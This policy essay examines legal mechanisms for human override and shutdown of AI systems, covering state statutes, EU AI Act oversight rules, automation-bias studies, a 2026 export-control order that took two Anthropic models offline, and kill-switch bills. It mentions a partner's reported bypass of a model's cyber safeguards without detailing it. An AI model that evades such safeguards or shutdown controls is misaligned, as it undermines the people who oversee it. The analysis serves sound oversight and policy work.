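Suppose a water utility lets an AI system control its pumps and chemical dosing. The first draft of Montana's law would have required its staff to have a way to take back control and to test whether they could run the plant without the AI. The enacted version, section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), lets the utility switch the system on before writing a policy. A plan it prepared under federal requirements meets the policy requirement. The law refers companies to the standard "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001.

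The introduced bill had weaknesses too. The word "reasonable" would have left a court to decide how fast a handover must be. The bill also would have required deployers to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause, which is sensible for a power grid but gives a company a reason to delay. Neither version names an enforcer or a penalty. Still, the introduced bill contained requirements that engineers could build to, while the enacted law is mostly a reading list for compliance officers.

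The amendment may also affect later attempts to require an off-switch. The act requires restrictions on private computing to serve a "compelling government interest", a test that governments rarely pass in court. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI and restore human control of infrastructure as one such interest. The enacted version instead lists making sure that a facility has a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, and a future legislature could change it. But a Montana city that wanted to require an off-switch for AI at its local power plant would now find the requirement harder to justify.

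### Decisions about individuals

Some state laws require a human to make certain decisions about individuals. Since 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny coverage on the ground that care isn't medically necessary, so an insurer can't leave the denial to software. Colorado's replacement AI law will instead offer human review after an unfavorable decision. Minnesota's privacy law lets people question the result of certain automated profiling, correct the data behind it and have the decision reevaluated, though it doesn't require a human to do the reevaluating.

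Many state privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling for important decisions. New Hampshire's opt-out covers only "solely automated" decisions, so a company may avoid offering it by adding an employee to approve the software's output. The federal phrase "a principal basis" has created the same problem.

From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations require businesses to let people opt out when automated technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. A business can avoid these rules by involving a human, but only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves the output without reviewing it wouldn't meet these conditions, although a regulator might struggle to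 prove that no review took place. A business that uses the technology can offer an appeal to a qualified human instead of the opt-out.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter design requirements. Article 14 will require providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

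Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. However, it requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of the bias, which may not be enough to prevent it.

### Can people actually do this?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. People tend to defer to software when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the result worse.

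Green also concludes that a human overseer can make a bad system look safe enough to adopt, and can then take the blame when it fails. Green would therefore require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned, and submit both for public review before adopting the system.

Recent experiments with newer AI mostly support Green's first point. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations that varied in racial bias. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of each race at about equal rates. When the AI strongly favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations even though they considered them poor or unimportant. The participants weren't professional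 recruiters making real hiring decisions, but a right to human review would not help much if reviewers reacted the same way.

Expertise and training don't reliably solve the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group's average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for the physicians who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but the physicians were free to reject the advice and had the knowledge to do so.

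*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and could ask an AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 points when the AI was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved performance, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

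These figures may also explain why organizations keep using AI that people oversee badly. If the AI is right with probability p, access to it improves average accuracy when p is above 37.5% (25p > 15(1 − p)). Most commercial systems are right far more often than that on the tasks they are bought for. An employer can therefore truthfully report that staff do better with the AI than without it, even if staff catch very few of its errors. An override law is meant to let people correct those errors, so average accuracy is the wrong measure of whether it works.

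Overriding an algorithm more often doesn't always improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A statute that encouraged officials to disagree with algorithms could therefore add errors, unless it also helped them learn when to disagree.

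Military experience shows that a formal power to intervene may do little under pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aviators. Operators were present and could in principle have intervened, but a Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained them to trust the software.

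### Writing override into a statute

A statute that names a human overseer needs to give that person at least time, information, authority and protection from punishment for disagreeing. California's privacy regulations address information and authority, and Kelly's bill addresses the information that weapon operators need. Time and protection get much less attention, perhaps because they cost money and restrict how managers run their staff.

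Time is the easiest of the four to measure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting. Under a law that required only a doctor's signature, such a process would count as human review. A drafter could set a minimum time per case, but employees can leave a file open while doing something else. A limit on the number of cases per reviewer would be harder to evade. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 in an eight-hour day, so a company that assigns each reviewer 300 cases a day isn't providing proper review.

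A person can't usefully check each decision of a system that must act within seconds, such as one that intercepts missiles or balances an electricity grid. For these systems, a statute should require people to set limits in advance instead of relying on case-by-case override. The limits could cover where the system may operate and what it may do before it needs fresh approval. Directive 3000.09 already does this for weapons by requiring an attack to stay within a set time and area.

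Besides the AI's answer, the reviewer needs the evidence behind the case, including facts the system did not use, and should know what kinds of mistakes the system tends to make. A reviewer who records a provisional judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation can then compare the two. Recording a judgment first takes longer, so a legislature might require it only for the most serious decisions, such as taking a child from a family.

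Authority to override an AI should include the power to change the result without a supervisor's permission. Employees also need protection from punishment, because managers can discourage overrides that the rules allow. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth has said it doesn't use the algorithm to decide coverage. A nurse with such a target could approve a longer stay for one patient, but doing so often would put the nurse's job at risk. A statute could ban targets for agreement with the AI and let employees sue if their employer punishes them for a good-faith override.

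A regulator would still need to know whether reviewers catch errors. A low override rate could mean that the AI makes few mistakes or that nobody is checking. A better test would be to insert cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers correct. If they corrected only 15 of 50, the law could require the company to reduce their workload, retrain them or stop using the system for those decisions. Airports test screeners' attention in a similar way, with X-ray software that adds fake weapons to images of ordinary bags. The test cases would need to look like ordinary work, and the company would have to fix any mistakes the reviewers missed before they affected anyone.

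## Can the government already order an AI model shut down?

The federal government has already caused one company to take two AI models offline, although no statute expressly authorizes it to order shutdowns. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

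### A voluntary review and a compulsory letter

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump ordered a voluntary review process for advanced models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design it. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House had planned a 90-day window but shortened it after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting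 requirement" for new models.

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on June 9, while agencies still had weeks to design the review. The two share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a license, "until further notice", to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg (2026) published the text four days later.

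By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide, although the letter did not tell it to switch anything off. Its other models kept running. AI companies don't normally ask new users for their nationality, as the R Street Institute points out, and users can disguise their location. Even an accurate location would not show that an engineer in San Francisco is a foreign national.

### Two accounts of the security problem

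Much of the government's public case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In his account, as summarized in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

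Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make safeguards unbreakable, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

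Anthropic published more evidence on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers and that in one case Fable had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, which the Wall Street Journal had reported. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the technical work. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily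 strong.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence either side has published, though it comes from the company that was losing business. Officials may also have worried about what else the same weakness could expose, and a test on minor vulnerabilities doesn't settle that. Without the government's own assessment, outsiders can't tell whether officials had found anything worse.

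### How the models came back

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the Mythos license requirement for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government could approve its few users by name. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports.

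The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable's users began to regain access on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In practice, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for defending software.

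Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable future models and to provide staff and computing power for joint testing. No statute required these commitments, some of which continued earlier cooperation. The government had considerable leverage because Anthropic was negotiating while its two newest models were under restriction.

### How export law reached a chatbot

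The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Under regulations from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter usually checks a published list to see whether its product needs a license. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have put some model weights on that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

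BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concern specific customers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world, which was unprecedented.

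Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. A section of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

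Both provisions fit the letter awkwardly. The risk of Chinese military use may be real for a model that is good at hacking, but it doesn't obviously justify cutting off a nurse in Portugal. Section 4817 also has its own process of interagency review and public notice. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that process (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments, but that doesn't answer the question about section 4817.

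The department also needed the concept of a deemed export to reach foreigners inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Suppose a Canadian engineer in Seattle, on a work visa, asks Fable to tidy a spreadsheet. On the department's theory, Anthropic exports Fable to Canada by letting the engineer use it. But the engineer receives only the spreadsheet and never sees the model's weights or source code, so the theory works only if access to a model counts as a release of its technology.

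### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Three days after the order, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework "facially plausible." He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who were needed to fix the safeguards.

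The government has a more promising argument that some of the model's outputs are controlled. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled, but a recipe would not be. To justify blocking all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

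Export controls on access alone are the hardest to defend. Such controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. BIS issued advisory opinions saying so in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June, as Mayer Brown notes. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. This suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers.

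The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls export law "a strained fit". Its author could read the letter, which Bloomberg published the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared. The letter named the two models but didn't mention particular outputs or any controlled item that the outputs could help someone make, so the department had not used the theory that Rozenshtein found most useful for reaching ordinary users.

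The essay also examines what "release" means. In a 2016 rulemaking, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

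The department's best reply may be that chats allow distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that sharing object code doesn't count as a release just because the code could be reverse engineered, so a chat shouldn't count as one just because the model could be distilled. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation can copy much of a model's ability without recovering its weights. Still, the risk comes from bulk querying, which might justify limiting how many questions an account can ask but does little to justify blocking the engineer with the spreadsheet.

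Rozenshtein and the essay disagree less than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein used "facially plausible" to mean that the government could point to a real body of law, in contrast to its attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Rozenshtein considered legally dubious. Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. The essay has the stronger argument about the wording of the actual letter.

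### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first legal challenge came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for trial lawyers and employs developers in Canada. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm from losing Fable "immediate, irreparable and existential". The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

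Legion argued that the order went beyond what any statute allowed. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine suits Legion's case fairly well, since the 2018 act is about exports and never mentions withdrawing an AI service from the whole market.

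A company has fewer arguments available here than in most suits against an agency. The 2018 act exempts the department's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company can't argue under that law that a letter was arbitrary. It has to show that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped its claims in early July, days after news that the government had rescinded the order (Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge had ruled on the claims. Anthropic, which had more at stake, had complied and negotiated. A willful violation of the export act can bring a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would challenge an order by ignoring it.

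A short-term order can therefore achieve its purpose before a court reviews it. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows how slow a full ruling can be. The company sued in March over its designation as a supply chain risk, and in late August a federal judge held the designation illegal, finding that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Courts can temporarily block an order within days, but judges are often reluctant to do so when the government cites national security.

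### Other powers the president might try

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the legal think tank LawAI, ranked the laws a president might use without waiting for Congress. It considered export controls, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act particularly promising. But it assessed oversight in general, including reporting and testing, and a shutdown order is harder to fit into these laws than a request for information. The memorandum also concluded that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

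**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it has a better record of covering services than export law does. But an amendment protects the flow of "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify, as Legion argued in its complaint. Harvard Law Review adds that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and that an existing emergency declaration on communications technology was designed for imports.

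Emergency economic powers and export law also share a more basic limitation because both depend on a foreign connection. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans throughout June. Neither clearly applies to a model that a company runs on American servers with American staff, even if the company has lost control of it.

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In February 2026, as *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, which is nearly the opposite of ordering a shutdown.

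The act's compulsory powers help the government obtain things, and none expressly lets it take a product off the market. A government lawyer might argue that the allocation power lets the government assign all of a model's servers to defense work, leaving none for the public. The statute's wording is broad enough to permit this argument, but presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, and a court might regard this use as a pretext. Kraus considers the act an unlikely basis for a stable system of government review. The act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran only through September 2026.

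People sometimes call **Section 606 of the Communications Act** the president's internet kill switch. The section, in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, gives the president two powers. Under subsection (c), the president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Under subsection (d), the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication", but only during a war or threat of war and for at most six months afterward.

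The triggers are loose because the act doesn't define "war" or "national emergency", as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out. Applying the act to a data center is harder. Subsection (c) lists a broader range of emergencies, but it doesn't help much because it covers radio stations, and a data center isn't one. The government could argue that the cables and switches connecting a data center are a wire facility, but closing them would also cut off every hospital, bank and shop that used the same building. The ordinary maximum fine for a company that disobeys is $5,000, although individuals can also face a year in prison.

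### Fast action without a procedure

Anthropic shut down both models less than seven hours after the letter arrived. It could act that quickly because they were hosted models, and a letter of this kind would be far less effective against an open-weight model. The June letter also didn't apply to foreign competitors. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that could find the same vulnerabilities Fable did in Anthropic's tests, stayed available throughout.

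The government had not published a standard for how capable a model had to be, or how weak its safeguards, before it would need a license. The four House members asked what criteria the department had used, whether it had tested other companies' models against them, and what would persuade it to restore access. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, officials either saw a difference they didn't explain or treated similar products differently.

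It also published no finding and held no hearing. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic did get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but a private request gave it no neutral official to hear its side and left no public record of the evidence. Whether the Constitution required more is a question of due process. The lack of an explanation also made the motive harder to judge. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, which encouraged suspicions of retaliation.

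The strongest reason for acting this way is urgency. Writing a regulation takes months, and publishing details of a bypass before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. These concerns could justify a sudden, confidential order that lasts a few days. They are a weaker reason for publishing no findings after Anthropic blocked the technique, since officials could have released a summary without the sensitive details. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs an orderly process, because otherwise the outcome depends on which chief executive can reach which cabinet secretary.

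Nothing in current law prevents the department from trying again. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has a clause meant to make its own procedure the only way to issue such orders. Until Congress passes something similar, the June letter gives the government leverage even when it isn't in force. In July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler answered that developers who skip the process in the June 2 executive order now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, according to S&P Global. A developer can still legally decline the review, but it risks receiving a letter a few days after release.

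## What would a shutdown requirement make developers build?

Anthropic took two models offline in less than seven hours in June 2026, but no US law required it to be able to do so. Two bills have proposed requiring large developers to keep an off-switch. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The AI Kill Switch Act has been before Congress since July 2026. The bills differ on when the duty begins, which copies of a model the switch must stop, and whether the government can order a company to use it.

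### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to have a way to shut down a covered model ready before they began training it. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training run, the model and all of the model's derivatives, so long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that had been fine-tuned (trained further on extra data). To comply, a developer would have needed to know where all its own copies were running, including those its researchers were still testing.

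The bill required the shutdown to be "prompt" but set no time limit. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol describing when they would shut a model down, publish a redacted copy, and hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, though the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Cloud companies would also have needed a shutdown switch. If a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run models. The requirement covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that marked a covered model. The cloud company's switch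 would have been useful if a developer had lost access to its own controls or refused to use them.

Much of the opposition came from people who build on open-weight models. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that a required kill switch would make programmers reluctant to build on a model that might later disappear. The final text mostly avoided this problem, because a copy on somebody else's computer is not "controlled by a developer." The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also described the duty as covering models that companies "directly control". But this meant a developer could have complied while every downloaded copy of an open-weight model kept running.

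Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about another clause in SB 1047, which required reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It made no exception for copies outside the developer's control. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model took over as its developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over a version it could neither inspect nor stop. This gave companies a reason to avoid open-weight releases, although the bill didn't ban them.

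Newsom (2024) did not mention the shutdown requirement in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. Newsom's main objection was that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by singling out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when no one was using it in a high-risk setting. This second objection is weaker against a shutdown requirement than against some of the bill's other duties, because a developer can't know in advance which use of a general-purpose model will go wrong.

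Two years later, in September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and asked a group of experts how to ensure that companies and the state could shut down dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November the group recommended that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The group's proposal would also let the state order a shutdown. Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants it passed before he leaves office in January (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7.

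### Four switches

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas belonged in a final AI law.

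The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to write rules through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Those rules would make covered companies maintain the technical capability to do four things:

1. Stop inference of a covered AI system.
2. Terminate users' access to it.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as risky.
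4. Shut the system down.

Stopping inference and ending users' access need separate controls. After a company closes its customer interface, its own staff may still be using the model, and agents that customers launched earlier may still be running on its servers. Halting inference cuts off the staff and also stops the agents, which can't take their next step without output from the model.

The third capability requires a company to recognize a "use pattern". Suppose 200 accounts each ask a few harmless-looking questions about the software that controls water plants. No single account stands out, so the company would need software that compares requests across accounts, and a way to block all 200 together. A risk that a user will break any law, or the company's own terms of service, is enough, even if the risk isn't catastrophic.

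The AI Kill Switch Act does not define "shut down." Courts usually try to give each item in a list its own meaning, so "shut down" probably requires more than stopping inference. It might require canceling scheduled jobs and preventing other software from restarting the model. SB 1047 expressly covered training, but the Act does not mention it. A switch that stops inference would still interrupt some training, because reinforcement learning involves running the model on tasks and training it on its scores.

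The bill also sets no time limit for a shutdown, so a company that needed three days to find and stop every copy could argue that it had the required capability. The bill doesn't require drills either. DHS would have to verify a shutdown after ordering one, and it could investigate or issue subpoenas earlier, but nobody would routinely check that the shutdown mechanism worked before an emergency. CISA could add a deadline and an annual test in its rules, but Congress would do better to write both into the statute, because an agency under pressure could easily leave them out.

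### Slowing down before shutting down

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, which the bill calls a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". A company could slow a model's inference, limit who can use it, reduce its computing power or disable one of its capabilities. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The measures would match how severe and immediate the risk was, and CISA would have to consider whether they could disrupt critical infrastructure.

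These intermediate steps could be more useful than the full off-switch. If an agent that schedules hospital staff started sending patient records to an outside website, the company could remove the agent's internet access and leave the scheduling running. If the model had become unreliable, the company could switch the hospital to last year's version. To do that quickly, the company would have to keep the old weights, the software that ran them and enough spare servers to handle the hospital's requests. That costs money, and companies often retire old models to free up servers.

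But CISA only has to "consider" this framework, so its final rules could require four blunt switches with no intermediate options. The timetable makes that more likely, because the first rules are due within 90 days of enactment, while the agency's voluntary standards for shutting down a model are due after 180. Companies could face a binding duty three months before they saw the technical advice. In 2022 Congress gave CISA about three and a half years to finish a rule on reporting cyberattacks, and CISA missed the deadline.

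### Orders, appeals and fines

DHS could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The action would have to be proportionate and could include any of the four listed. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would report to Congress on each order.

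Because the company must keep the weights, a shutdown under the bill would be reversible. Investigators could study the model, and the company could restart it if the order turned out to be a mistake. But the bill doesn't specify how an order ends. It sets no expiry date and no test a company could meet to have the order lifted.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would be considered denied. If both sides used all their time, the model would be off for a week before the company had a decision. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, and the text doesn't seem to require it to wait for DHS first. The court could presumably pause the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

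The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed its revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay $20 million a day than to switch off its main product. DHS could refer that company to the attorney general, who could ask a court to order compliance, and defying a court order is riskier than paying a fine.

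A clause on minor violations could undermine these requirements. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause is presumably meant for paperwork errors and brief faults, but an off-switch that doesn't work is also a technical defect. A company whose switch failed during an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to repair it. Because the 30 days start at discovery, the clause also gives companies a reason not to test. Congress could fix this by excluding the four required capabilities from the clause.

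### Which companies would have to comply?

The bill covers AI systems that a company developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same dollar figure but also required more than 10^26 operations. To compare the two tests, take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and assume that training achieves 40% of that peak. The number of operations that $100 million buys is then:

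($100 million ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4

| Price per chip-hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.4 × 10^26 | $69 million |
| $2 | 7.2 × 10^25 | $139 million |
| $4 | 3.6 × 10^25 | $278 million |

The prices are illustrative. At $2 an hour, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover somewhat smaller models than a law set at 10^26 operations would. The two thresholds are equal at about $1.44 an hour. Below that price, or with a faster chip at the same price, the dollar test is more lenient. Falling prices would therefore let developers use more computing before the law applied, whereas a safety law should allow less if training methods are also improving.

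Neither test now identifies frontier models very well. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December, so SB 1047 would not have covered them. The AI Kill Switch Act might still cover some. At $2 an hour, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations cost $111 million, enough to be covered, but one that took 5 × 10^25 cost only $69 million. Other proposals have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act and Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate this year, both use 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

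A lot depends on how a regulator would count computing costs. The bill refers to computing used to "develop" a system, which could include failed experiments and generating training data as well as the final training run. It also doesn't specify whether to use current prices or those at the time of training, whereas SB 1047 specified prices at the start of training.

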